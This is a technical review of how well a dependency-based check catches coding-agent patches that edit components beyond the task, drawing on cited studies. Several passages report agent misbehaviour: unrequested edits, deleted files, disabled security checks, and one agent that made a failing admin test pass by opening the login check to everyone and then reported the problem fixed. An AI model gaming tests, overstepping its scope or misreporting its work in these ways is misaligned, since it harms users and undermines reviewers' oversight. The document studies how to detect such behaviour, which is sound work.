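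Old violations are one reason to use actual dependencies rather than permitted ones. The shop's baseline tolerates an import of `orders.baskets` by `billing.refunds`, which the team would like to remove. Until they do, the refund code still runs code in `orders`, and a bug there may cause a wrong refund. The permitted graph has no arrow from `billing` to `orders`, so a check based on it would flag a good repair in `orders`.

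However, extracted imports omit connections through events, database tables and names held in strings. Fixing a fault in an event that `orders` sends to `notifications` may require edits in both, and neither version of R(T) allows for that. Tiwari and colleagues warn that their import extraction, which relies on text patterns for most languages, misses some dependencies.

A dependency graph can also contain more than the source code suggests. Bazel runs its queries on the dependencies declared in `BUILD` files, but by default the results also include tools that those files don't mention, such as a compiler for message formats. A team that used the unfiltered results would allow every task that needs such a tool to edit the tool's code, if that code is in the repository. Bazel has an option to exclude these tools.

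Cycles make the actual dependency graph less useful in badly tangled code. If ten components form a loop, each depends on the other nine, so an agent working on one may edit all ten. A team with such code would get more from the permitted graph, provided the rules describe the structure the team wants.

The two versions can also be used together. For a task on the checkout page, an edit to `notifications` is outside the actual dependencies but inside the permitted ones, so the check could flag it as slightly unusual. For the free-shipping task, an edit to `billing` is outside both and deserves more attention.

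### New dependencies that the rules allow

Comparing the dependency graphs from before and after a patch also shows which dependencies the patch added. Suppose the owner asks for a corrected label on the checkout page. The agent corrects it, but also makes `api/checkout.py` import `notifications` and email a reminder to customers who leave without paying. The linter passes the patch because `api` may import `notifications`, and the touched-component check passes it because only `api` changed. But the list of new dependencies includes one from `api/checkout.py` to `notifications`, which a label correction is unlikely to need.

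A new import that the rules permit is weaker evidence than a flagged component, because the team approved such imports in advance and ordinary features need them all the time. The import may even be a sign of good work, if the agent used an existing function instead of writing its own copy. If the build failed whenever a patch added a permitted dependency, an agent could avoid the failure by duplicating code.

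Comparing dependencies between components can miss a new import, because the shop's rules permit only seven such dependencies and a shop that has run for several years probably uses most of them already. In the label example, `api/account.py` already imports `notifications`, so the comparison would show nothing new. Comparing dependencies between files would reveal the new import, but also many harmless ones. A reasonable compromise is to list new dependencies between files only when they cross from one component to another, and to show them to the reviewer without failing the build.

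### Tools that compute affected components

Several build tools already do part of this work so that developers of large codebases can test only what a patch could break. An older edition of Nx's *Run Only Tasks Affected by a PR* describes the steps. Nx gets the changed files from Git, finds the projects they belong to, and then adds every project that depends on those. In the page's example, a patch changes the library `lib10`. The libraries `lib4` and `lib5` import it, and the application `app2` imports both of them, so Nx lists all four projects as affected.

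In the last step, Nx goes up from the edits to the components that might break. This is the opposite direction from R(T), since the touched-component check goes down from the task to the components that might contain the fault. In Nx's example, a task in `lib5` could plausibly involve `lib10`, because `lib5` imports it. A task in `lib1` couldn't, because no chain leads from `lib1` to `lib10`. Nx lists the same four projects in both cases because it doesn't use the task.

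Using the affected list in place of the touched components would therefore be a mistake. P1, the smallest possible repair, affects `orders` and `api`. The check would flag `api` because it isn't in R(T), even though the agent never opened that folder. P4 affects all five components, and the check would flag three of them.

What the check needs from these tools is the intermediate result, before they add dependents:

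- Nx finds the changed projects on the way to its result. Since version 24, it selects affected tasks by their input files, as the Nx documentation now explains, so a changed test file no longer triggers a rebuild of everything above it. The command `nx graph --affected` still shows whole projects.
- Turborepo, another tool for repositories with many packages, gives a reason for each package it lists. According to Turborepo's *Skipping tasks*, one such reason is "FileChanged", which could be used to separate edited packages from their dependents.
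- dependency-cruiser has an `--affected` option that shows the files changed since a given revision together with their dependents, and a `--collapse` option that merges files into folders, as Tessl's *CLI Tools* describes.
- Bazel has a separate query for each direction. In Bazel's *Query guide*, `deps` lists everything a target needs, and `rdeps` lists what somebody might break by changing it.

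Bazel comes closest to providing the whole check. One query finds the package that contains a changed file, a `deps` query gives R(T) from the declared dependencies, and a `somepath` query prints a dependency chain from one target to another. If an agent is working on a task in `orders`, `somepath` shows the reviewer the chain that makes an edit to `core` plausible, but finds no chain to `billing`.

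### Expected and actual joint changes

The closest research to this check predates coding agents. *Detecting Software Modularity Violations* (Wong, Cai and colleagues, 2011) presented Clio, a tool that compares which components should change together, given the program's structure, with which components did change together in the project's history. The researchers tried it on 15 releases of Hadoop Common and 10 releases of Eclipse's Java tools. For hundreds of the discrepancies Clio found, developers later either recognised a design problem or restructured the code.

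Clio and the touched-component check both compare expected edits with actual ones, and both can find problems in code that breaks no import rule. But Wong and colleagues blamed a mismatch on the code's structure rather than the edit. If `orders` and `billing` keep changing together although neither uses the other, both probably contain the same decision, such as how to round a discount. In Parnas's terms, the design has failed to hide that decision in one module, so a developer who edits both components is doing what the task requires. *Architecture Anti-patterns*, by Mo, Cai and colleagues, continued this work with a set of automatically detectable structural flaws, which it links to high maintenance costs.

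A flagged component therefore has at least two possible explanations. The agent may have gone beyond its task, or the structure may not show a real connection. P2 could be either. If the invoices and the shipping charge have to handle fractions of a cent the same way, an agent that changes only `orders` leaves the shop with two inconsistent rules.

*Enhancing Software Maintenance* (2024) suggests that such connections are not rare. It presents a tool that predicts which methods will change together, and examines 20 of the pairs the tool ranked highest, from four repositories. Twelve pairs were in the same class. Of the other eight, the dependency graph would have explained only the three connected by a direct call. The remaining five had no explicit structural dependency but did closely related work, so developers needed to change them together. The sample is tiny and doesn't show how many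 of those pairs crossed a component boundary, but R(T) would wrongly flag any that did.

A comparison is easier when someone has already made the change. *Change2Task* (2026) turns past changes in real repositories into tasks for coding agents, which involves recreating each change in a more recent version of the code. One of its automatic tests compares the components affected by the original change with those affected by the recreated one. The test rejects cases where a narrow change has become one that needs broad, unrelated edits, which the paper calls scope inflation, and cases where a substantial change has become trivial. This avoids the guesswork in R(T), because the original developer's patch shows which components the task needed. It doesn't work for the owner's new request, which nobody has carried out yet.

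For new requests, the project's history is the best substitute. If `orders` and `billing` have changed together in a third of the past changes to `orders`, a patch that touches both is ordinary, and the check could lower the flag's priority. If they have never changed together in five years, the flag deserves a closer look. This works only if the history is mostly free of out-of-scope edits. Once a project has accepted a few hundred patches in which agents edited `billing` without being asked, the check will begin to treat those edits as normal, because they also count as joint changes.

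## How often coding agents break stated rules

An import linter can help find overreaching patches only if agents sometimes add forbidden imports. They seem to do so rarely in real projects. Agents look much worse at respecting a program's design in benchmarks, but most benchmarks measure something other than imports.

### From written rules to import checks

Ghimire and Damian looked for dependency rules in the context files of 3,346 open-source projects. A broad keyword search returned 1,645 sentences, and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, helped to pick out the 357 that state a dependency rule. An import checker can't test about half of these, for instance because they name parts of the system that don't correspond to folders. After splitting sentences that held several rules, they had 184 checkable rules from 115 projects. Of these, 126 restrict imports between parts of the project,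 and the other 58 restrict the use of an outside library, for example by letting only one folder import it directly.

The model also rewrote each rule as a list of covered, exempt and forbidden folders, and Ghimire checked each list against the original sentence. An ordinary program, not the model, then compared the import statements with these lists and reported violations. The program skipped type-only imports, tests, examples and scripts.

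The 115 projects are about 3% of the sample. The share with dependency rules may be higher, because teams can keep these rules in a linter's configuration instead of the context file.

### Rules that the code already broke

Many rules were already broken when they were written. The checker reported breaks in 51 of the 184 rules, and human review confirmed 33 (18%). In 26 of those 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first context file. One project told its agents not to import Material UI, a library of interface components, when its own code imported it 132 times. That number had fallen to 74 by the end of the study. Another project banned Go's standard JSON package from business code that imported it 107 times, and the number was still 107 at the end.

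Several of these rules describe a migration in progress, but only a few context files include a note that the rule is a goal. Without that note, an agent reads a ban in its instructions and 107 counterexamples in the code, and nobody has yet tested which it follows. A team that turns such a rule into a build check also needs a baseline of existing violations from the start.

Of the 51 rules the checker reported as broken at the start, 50 were still broken at the end. But the researchers followed the files for a median of only 67 days, which is short for a migration.

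### New breaks in later commits

To see who breaks existing rules, Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes) in 96 projects, each of which changed at least one file that a rule covers. They counted a commit as breaking a rule if it added a forbidden import, unless it removed the same import elsewhere and so had only moved code. They called a commit agent-assisted if it had a visible trace of an agent, such as a co-author line naming Claude or a branch named after an agent.

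| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits examined | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Flagged by the checker | 7 (0.4%) | 23 (0.4%) |
| Confirmed by human review | 5 (0.29%) | 9 (0.16%) |

In one confirmed violation, an agent imported a windowing toolkit into a layer that is supposed to be independent of the display. In another, an agent used an interface library directly instead of going through the project's own wrapper.

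The agent-assisted commits broke rules about 1.8 times as often as the others, but this is very weak evidence because there were only 14 breaks in total. With two fewer breaks, the agent-assisted rate would have been 0.17%, against 0.16% for the other commits. The gap also appears only after human review, which confirmed five of the seven flags on agent-assisted commits and nine of the 23 on other commits.

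Raw rates can mislead when agents do more of their work in projects whose rules are easy to break. Ghimire and Damian therefore compared the two groups within each project and combined the results into an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. The ratio was 2.6, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2. Using all 30 flags instead of only the confirmed ones gives 2.4, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the review. But only eight of the 51 projects with both kinds of commit had any confirmed break, and leaving out a single project gives a ratio anywhere from 1.9 to 5.4, depending on the project. The researchers roughly estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits, or around 100 confirmed breaks.

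Agents also repaired fewer existing violations. Of 29 commits that removed a forbidden import, two were agent-assisted, while about seven would be expected if agent-assisted and other commits removed them at the same rate. This may reflect well on agents, because an agent that keeps to its assigned task, such as fixing a bug, will leave unrelated old imports alone.

The true rates are probably higher than the table shows. The researchers checked 100 unflagged commits and found no missed breaks, but a sample of that size can't rule out misses in up to about 3% of commits, which is many times the confirmed rate. In a separate sample of 40 rules that the checker had reported as intact, five had been broken. The study also covers only finished commits, so it has no record of forbidden imports that an agent added and then removed before the commit because of a linter or a reviewer.

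Even so, the confirmed rate is about one in 350 agent-assisted commits. Unneeded edits are far more common by Goel and colleagues' measure, so a linter that fires that rarely can't be finding many of them.

### Agent work without a visible trace

A developer can let an agent write a change and then commit it under their own name. If no trace of the agent remains, the commit is counted in the "other" group. Reviewers examined 53 commits from that group and found three with an agent trace that the automatic search had missed. No review can identify agent-written commits that have no trace.

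Hidden agent work pulls the two rates together, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Let h be the share of "other" commits that an agent helped to write, a the rate at which agent-assisted commits break rules, and p the rate for people working alone. The study observes a for the first group, and for the second it observes

h × a + (1 − h) × p = 0.16%.

Suppose hidden agent work breaks rules as often as visible agent work, so a is 0.29% in both groups. If h is 6%, as in the sample of 53, then p is about 0.15% and agents break rules about twice as often as people. If h is 30%, p is 0.10% and the ratio is nearly three. The observed ratio would be 1.8 in both cases.

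Collecting 54,000 commits would narrow the interval around the odds ratio, but the extra commits would also contain hidden agent work. A study could avoid this problem by using commits from a company that logs every agent session, or by giving the same tasks to agents and people.

### False alarms from translated rules

Human review rejected 16 of the 30 flagged commits. Ghimire and Damian don't break down the reasons for those rejections, but they do for the 18 rules that the checker wrongly reported as broken from the start. In most of those cases, the structured version of the rule didn't match the original sentence, or it left out an exception that the team had stated somewhere, such as in a linter's configuration. In two cases, the checker had traced an import to the wrong target.

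The web shop's rules show how easily this happens. A person can easily understand the rule "The components in the middle layer must not import one another", but the dependency-cruiser version needs its `pathNot` line to avoid flagging imports within `billing`. Four of the real rules had this form, applying separately to each of several sibling folders.

Of 80 rules that the checker reported as intact, only two had a translation that didn't fully match the rule. A low number is expected because a translation that forbids too much causes the checker to flag the rule, so bad translations are concentrated among the flagged rules.

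The checker wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the commits it examined, which is a low error rate by ordinary standards. But real violations were just as rare, so about half of its flags were wrong. Build checks that a model generates from an `AGENTS.md` file will probably have a similar problem until a person has tried each rule on the existing code. A team that writes its linter rules directly avoids having a model translate them, and it notices a bad rule as soon as the build fails for no good reason.

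### Design constraints from code review

Teams state most of their design preferences in code review comments and never put them in a rule file. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects such preferences into a benchmark called SWE-Shield, which has 495 issues from six projects, including the web framework Django, and 1,787 links between an issue and a relevant design constraint.

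A language model extracted design suggestions from old review threads, six comments at a time. It then compared the code before and after each discussion to see whether the developer had adopted the suggestion, and merged similar suggestions into constraints. Each constraint describes a design problem, the accepted ways of solving it, and when each applies. Two annotators checked every proposed link to an issue, a third settled disagreements, and about a quarter of the links were dropped.

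Three language models judged the agents' patches by majority vote. A patch satisfied the design if it complied with every constraint that applied to it. Agents satisfied the design on 33% to 43% of the easier issues (from SWE-bench Verified) and on 39% to 50% of the harder ones (from SWE-bench Pro). Another 36% to 43% of patches violated at least one constraint, and no constraint applied to the rest.

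Whether a patch passed its tests was almost unrelated to whether it satisfied the design. On the harder issues, the best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied the design in 53% of the patches that passed their tests and 48% of those that failed. Yu and colleagues measured this association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and it was no higher than 0.12 for any agent.

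The researchers also showed the agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with violations fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so not knowing the constraints explains only a small part of the violations. Most agents also passed fewer tests after the revision.

Most of the constraints concern matters such as error handling, consistent interfaces and the reuse of existing functions, so these figures are not rates of broken dependency rules. In one Django example, reviewers wanted the file-locking code to catch only one narrow kind of error, but the agent's patch caught a much broader one. Both versions import the same things, so an import linter would accept both.

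The judges are another weakness, as they agreed with human experts 81% of the time on a sample of 318 patches. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* that models detected violations accurately when the decision was directly visible in the code, but less accurately when it depended on deployment or on knowledge held in the organisation. Yu and colleagues give no comparable rate for people. They mention that some patches accepted by the projects' own developers also fail to meet the constraints, so the benchmark doesn't show that agents are worse at following them than the developers they would replace.

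### Explicit structural rules in benchmarks

Two smaller pieces of evidence do concern explicit rules about structure. In *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, Slater (2025) asked three models to write a small book-lending service. The prompt required the innermost layer to be pure Python, with no database code and no outside libraries. Slater then complained in the prompt that this layer was too slow and demanded a cache, which could lead a model to import a storage library where the rule forbids it.

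GPT-5.1 never broke the rule, Claude 4.5 Sonnet broke it in one run of five, and Llama 3 8B broke it in four of five. Claude's violation was importing `time`, Python's built-in clock module, which doesn't make one component depend on another. With five runs per model, these results are anecdotal, and Llama 3 8B was a small model even when Slater tested it. Still, they suggest that violation rates transfer badly between settings because they depend on how strongly the task encourages breaking the rule.

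In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to write server programs and added structural requirements, such as prescribed layers or ways of reaching the database. The added requirements lowered the agents' test pass rate by 27 points on average, according to Ghimire and Damian. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, puts the loss at 30 points, over 80 tasks and seven models. The agents in SWE-Shield that lost passing tests while improving their design fit the same pattern. If following a structure makes it harder for an agent to get the program working, a project that judges patches only by tests gives the agent a reason to drop the structure.

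### Program structure after a project adopts agents

Broken rules can be counted only in projects that have written their rules down. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) counted architectural smells instead. These are patterns in a dependency graph that usually indicate a design problem, such as cycles or a package that half the system depends on. They compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of them, using monthly snapshots from six months before adoption to six months after.

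The design subtracts the change in the other projects from the change in the adopting projects. If smells rose by 5% in the adopting projects and by 4% in the others over the same months, the estimated effect of adoption would be about 1%. The actual estimate was an increase of 1.1%, which chance could easily explain. The interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

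The same projects grew by an extra 12.8% in lines of code, while the number of smells hardly changed. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against taking this drop as proof that agents improve architecture.

A smell count can also miss violations of a dependency rule. When the shop's agent made `billing` import `orders`, it broke the layers contract but created no cycle, because `orders` imports only `core`. Cycles made up nearly all of the smells in the study, so a hundred imports like that one could leave the total almost unchanged. Larsen and Moghaddam say that they measure the shape of the graph, and that their method can't show whether the code follows the design its team intended.

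Other reasons for caution are that the effect on density was still growing in the sixth month, and that some of the largest projects dropped out because the analysis tool ran out of memory. The smell count also covers the whole project, including all the code people wrote after adopting agents.

### Programs that agents write from scratch

Results are much worse when agents start with an empty folder. *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) tested five models on 90 programming-contest problems. It also tested MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play the roles in a software company, on building whole programs from lists of requirements. More capable models wrote longer and more tightly coupled code. In the larger programs, the amount of code predicted structural problems almost perfectly, and programs that ran correctly were no better built than those that failed. Neither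 detailed requirements nor examples of good practice helped. The paper uses the term "modular mirage" for the way agents spread code over separate files without giving each file a coherent job.

In the Java projects studied by Larsen and Moghaddam, the amount of code grew but the number of smells did not. Those projects were about six years old on average, with packages already in place and maintainers who could reject changes. An agent adding a feature there can usually copy the existing structure, whereas MetaGPT's agents had to invent one.

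*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. At each step the agent gets a new requirement and the code it wrote before, but no memory of the earlier conversation. One problem begins as a search tool for Python files and later needs to support five more languages, so an agent that wrote Python's details into every function has to rewrite a lot of code.

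Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call structural erosion. They gave each function a mass, its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines, and defined erosion as the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. This differs from Perry and Wolf's sense of erosion, which is violated architecture. For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120. Four functions, each with four paths and 25 lines, have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 80 together. A program made of these five functions has an erosion of 120 / 200 = 0.6.

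Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 Python projects' histories. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding nearly identical branches for each new option. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, average erosion fell by a third to a half or more in three models, but for two of them the code still got worse from the first step to the last.

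The benchmark's comparison with people puts agents at a disadvantage. Each step adds a whole feature, while many commits in a real project are small, so the finding that agents' code erodes five times as fast per step overstates the difference. The benchmark also has no reviewer, and the agents received no reward for tidy code. The models were current in the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

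### Why the results differ

| Study | Code the agents worked on | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ghimire and Damian | existing projects, single commits | new forbidden imports |
| Yu and colleagues | existing projects, single issues | departures from reviewers' design advice |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | existing projects, six months | cycles and similar patterns in the graph |
| Zhu and colleagues | new programs, one attempt | code and design smells |
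| Orlanski and colleagues | the agents' own code, three to eight steps | complexity packed into large functions |

Most of the disagreement comes from the last column. Suppose the shop's owner asks for ten changes to the shipping charge over a year, and the agent adds a branch to `shipping_fee` each time. By the end, Orlanski and colleagues would score the function as badly eroded, and a reviewer would have objected to half of the branches. The linter and the smell counter report nothing, because the dependency graph hasn't changed. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, without testing it, that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them. They offer this explanation to reconcile their result with an earlier study of 806 projects that had adopted the coding tool Cursor, in which code complexity rose by 41%.

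Selection also affects the measured rate. Commits in a public project's history have usually passed tests and often review, while a benchmark counts every patch an agent produces. If reviewers reject most forbidden imports, agents could attempt them often and the rate in the commit history could still be 0.29%. A linter that runs while the agent is still working could flag violations at several times that rate.

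The two studies of real projects also cover short periods, while the harm from imports that cross a boundary builds slowly, as each one makes the next look normal. None of the five studies tracks a stated set of import rules through a long series of agent patches. SlopCodeBench comes closest, but its problems deliberately leave the internal structure to the agent, so there is no rule to break. It would take fairly little effort to give its agents a layers contract at the first step and count new violations at each later step. The results would show whether the rate of one commit in 350 is stable or starting to rise.

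## How often a component check would mark the right changes

The touched-component check flags a patch that edits a component the task could not plausibly involve. No published study appears to have measured how often these flags are right, but researchers have measured related quantities such as unneeded code, edits to unrelated files and the number of files in an ordinary patch. These figures put rough limits on the answer, and a short calculation shows which matter most.

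### Three shares and the result

Let b be the share of patches that contain an unrequested edit in a component other than the task component. Let r be the share of those patches that the check catches, and f the share of all other patches that it flags by mistake. For simplicity, call the other patches sound, although some will contain unrequested edits inside the task component, where the check can't see them. The share of flags that are right is then

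b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

In an invented example, agents submit 1,000 patches, of which 50 are out of scope (b = 5%). The check catches 30 of those 50 (r = 60%) and also flags 95 of the 950 sound patches (f = 10%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 flags, 30 (24%) are correct. The check wrongly flags only one sound patch in ten, but there are 19 sound patches for every bad one, so most of its flags are wrong.

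A reviewer who reads only the flagged patches still sees 60% of the out-of-scope patches while reading an eighth of the total. Of the unflagged patches, 2.3% are out of scope, compared with 5% overall. A team could reasonably use such a check to choose which patches to read closely, but a flag would be a bad reason to reject a patch automatically.

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

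| Change to the example | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| none | 24% |
| 1% of patches are out of scope | 6% |
| 20% of patches are out of scope | 60% |
| the check catches 30% of them | 14% |
| the check catches all of them | 34% |
| the check flags 20% of sound patches | 14% |
| the check flags 1% of sound patches | 76% |

Catching more bad patches does little to raise the share of flags that are right. If the check caught every bad patch but still flagged a tenth of the sound ones, about two in three flags would be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, f, the share of sound patches flagged, would have to fall to about 3%.

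### Unneeded code in agents' patches

The largest relevant data set comes from Goel and colleagues, who undid each block of a patch and reran the tests. Their experiment covered 18 models and included the patches for SWE-bench Verified and another 932 for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. They also replayed each agent's edits to find the step that wrote each block.

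On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' patches for the same tasks. On DeepSWE, the figures were 20% and about 21%. The models differed a lot. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. A team that switches models could therefore see a large change in b and in how far it can trust a flag.

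Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code in fix steps, where they write what they present as their solution, and only 4% in steps spent exploring the code or reproducing the bug. This suggests that much of the unneeded code is close to the repair and that it is rarely a forgotten debugging line in a distant file.

### Unneeded and unrequested

The tests may pass without a block that the person who set the task asked for. Suppose the shop's owner wants the free-shipping rule fixed and also wants the basket page to say "free". If no test covers the wording, the new wording counts as unneeded. A block can also count as needed although nobody asked for it, as when an agent makes the shipping test pass by changing how `round_money` rounds every amount in the shop.

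Goel and colleagues investigated the first kind of mismatch. For 3,559 unneeded code blocks, a language model wrote short scripts that call the changed code. The researchers ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version:

- For 36% of the blocks, the developer's version behaved like the full patch. The developer had made an equivalent change, and the tests didn't cover it.
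- For 45%, it behaved like the patch without the block. Goel and colleagues class these blocks as unrequested changes in behaviour.
- For 11%, the scripts found no difference in behaviour.
- For the remaining 8%, the evidence was mixed or the developer's version matched neither.

Fewer than half of the unneeded blocks are therefore clear cases of unrequested behaviour. Even for those, "unrequested" means only that the original developer didn't do the same thing. The researchers prepared 80 blocks for people to label but left the labelling to future work, so no reviewer has yet judged which blocks should be removed.

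### How far the excess lies from the repair

A component check can catch an unneeded code block only if the block lies in a component the task didn't involve. Goel and colleagues, who measured distance by function, found that 43% of 3,753 unneeded blocks lay outside every function the developer changed. The other 57% were in functions the developer had also changed. Those functions belong to components the task did involve, so no component check could flag the blocks.

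The 43% is harder to interpret because it includes any unneeded block outside the developer's functions, whether in the next function of the same file or in a distant part of the program. But it does allow a rough upper limit on b. About 1,600 blocks (43% of 3,753) were spread over roughly 6,600 patches. Even if each were in a different patch, no more than a quarter of the patches would contain one. Patches with such a block in another component must be rarer still.

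This ceiling applies to small, well-specified bug fixes that passed their tests. It excludes unrequested edits without which the tests would fail, such as the one to `round_money`, and edits to tests, documentation and settings. Failed patches may contain more stray edits, since an agent that can't find the fault has more reason to try changes elsewhere.

Goel and colleagues also tried two ways to find unneeded code without the benchmark's hidden tests, and their results provide a baseline for the touched-component check. When they asked models to justify each block of a finished patch and drop any they couldn't justify, 66% of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded blocks. Reverting every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests found 67% of the unneeded blocks, and 46% of the reverted blocks were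 unneeded. Both methods can also find unneeded code inside the task component. But the second applied to only 2,495 of the patches, and 11% of those no longer solved the task afterwards.

### Counts of out-of-scope edits

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts stray edits more directly. The researchers gave agents small tasks in 115 real repositories and compared the files before and after each run. One measure is the share of runs in which the agent changed an existing file that the task gave it no reason to change.

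| Task | Runs with a change to an unrelated file |
|---|---|
| write one missing function | 0% to 3.2% |
| delete, add to or reorganise files | 0% to 21.5% |
| run or test a function | 0% to 30% |

The ranges cover ten combinations of agent and model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 changed an unrelated file in 1% of the function-writing runs, 8% of the file-management runs and 8.5% of the runs that only involved running or testing code. Do and colleagues trace the highest rates to OpenHands, an agent whose file tool allows writing even when the task only requires reading.

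An unrelated file may be in the same component as the task, so these rates are upper limits on how often edits cross a boundary. The function-writing tasks are closest to ordinary maintenance, but they told the agent exactly which file and function to complete, which real requests seldom do. The models date from 2025. If the rate in practice were 1%, about 6% of flags would be correct in the table of invented cases above.

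### The overeager-action benchmark

Qu and colleagues studied agents that exceed their authority on harmless requests. Each of the 500 scenarios in their benchmark has a task, a small set of files and several traps. A trap is a fixed test on the record of the run, such as whether a certain file is gone. The record includes shell commands, the agent's internal edits, and copies of the files before and after the run. To check that a scenario separated careful agents from careless ones, the researchers scripted a cautious, a moderate and an overeager way of doing the task. They kept the scenario only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the overeager one.

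Across about 7,500 runs, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the model and, more strongly, on the agent product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Unneeded code doesn't seem to depend on the product in this way. Goel and colleagues compared three models in Claude Code and in GitHub's Copilot tool and found almost the same share of needed code in both. Permission prompts may therefore prevent deletions without reducing the unneeded code in patches.

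These rates can't serve as values of b. Most of the traps concern deleted files, passwords, settings and disabled security checks. The benchmark's scope creep category has 25 scenarios, but in a repeat of the main experiment three of the four products never set off its traps. The fourth, Codex CLI, did so in 9.3% of runs, a handful of cases. The automatic judge also flags too many runs. In a sample of 50, it marked 25 as overeager, and human reviewers agreed on 19.

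The touched-component check would miss a harmful change in one of the published runs. The user wrote that a test of an administration page was failing with "unauthorized" and asked the agent to make it pass. The agent rewrote the shared login check to let everybody through, then reported the problem fixed. Because the administration page depends on the login check, the login check is among the components the task could plausibly involve. The touched-component check would therefore pass the patch, even though the patch is far more harmful than an unwanted change to an email.

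### Other estimates, and the effect of stating the scope

Lim and Neo had a language model continue real coding sessions towards a tempting situation, then scored how far the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Three models from 2026 averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten of the 900 sessions scored 1. Serious overreach was therefore uncommon even in situations chosen to provoke it.

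The figure is much higher in the pilot by Eun and colleagues, where, by the published scores, more than half of the edits the agent made from the request alone were ones the evaluators didn't expect. Part of the difference is that a list of expected edits is a stricter standard than a set of tests, because any edit missing from the list counts as extra, even a harmless alternative.

Eun and colleagues also come closest to testing a boundary check. When they told the agent beforehand what role each relevant file played in the task, extra edits fell from 56 to 22 and missed edits from 62 to 34. But they didn't flag finished patches, so their result doesn't measure false alarms.

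Stating the scope reduces b. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), between 13 and 54 of each product's 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes, and none did once the requests stated their scope. Naming the component in every request also makes the check more reliable, because it removes the need to guess the task component. But there are then fewer out-of-scope changes to find. If b falls from 5% to 1% and nothing else changes, the share of correct flags falls from 24% to 6%, so reviewers will like the check less even though the team is better off.

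### Sound patches that cross components

The false-alarm rate f depends on how often a proper change needs edits in a component that the task component doesn't use. No source seems to report this rate for agents. The number of files in the original developers' patches gives a partial answer, and *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* lists it for four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Files per patch | Functions per patch |
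|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | bug fixes | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | bug fixes | 1.84 | 3.28 |
| FeatBench | new features | 2.35 | 4.03 |
| SWE-bench Pro | fixes, features and refactoring | 5.22 | 10.70 |

These are averages over the tasks that require changes to functions. Every patch in SWE-bench Verified changes at least one file, so an average of 1.18 means that at most 18% of patches change two or more. A patch needs at least two files to touch two components, so at most 18% of these patches could touch more than one component, however the team divides the code. If the check has the right task component, it would flag fewer than that, because the second component is often one that the first depends on.

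The same reasoning gives no useful limit for the other three benchmarks. Patches in SWE-bench Pro change 5.22 files on average, so every patch could span several components, or each could stay within a single folder. A false-alarm rate measured on SWE-bench Verified would therefore probably underestimate the rate for teams that ask agents to build features and refactor code.

Some tasks involve many components because they change what programmers call cross-cutting concerns, such as logging, access rights and translation. If the shop's owner asks for the order number in every log message, the agent has to edit every component that writes log messages. Suppose such tasks account for 8% of the sound patches. A check that takes `orders` as the task component will flag nearly all of them, which puts f close to 8% before counting any other mistakes. The team can list every component as a task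 component for these requests, but then the check can't flag anything.

Hidden connections, such as those Wong and colleagues found in Hadoop and Eclipse, add to the total. But the researchers' count of structural problems doesn't measure the share of patches these connections affect.

A patch can also cross components because it does several jobs. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified 213 accepted pull requests (patches proposed for a project) made with Claude Code and 221 made by the same developers without it. Of the agent-assisted ones, 40% had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the others. The most common combinations added tests to a feature, a fix or a refactoring, which reviewers usually want. The developer may also have asked for both jobs, so the higher rate isn't necessarily evidence of overreach. The data come from the first months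 after Claude Code's release in early 2025, so the rate may have changed since.

The check may flag edits made for a job that is missing from its input, as it may when a user adds a request halfway through a session. A team that derives the task component from a request's title will therefore get more false alarms than one that uses the whole conversation.

The 10% in the invented example is at least plausible, and it matches the share of exceptions that arc42's sample requirement allows.

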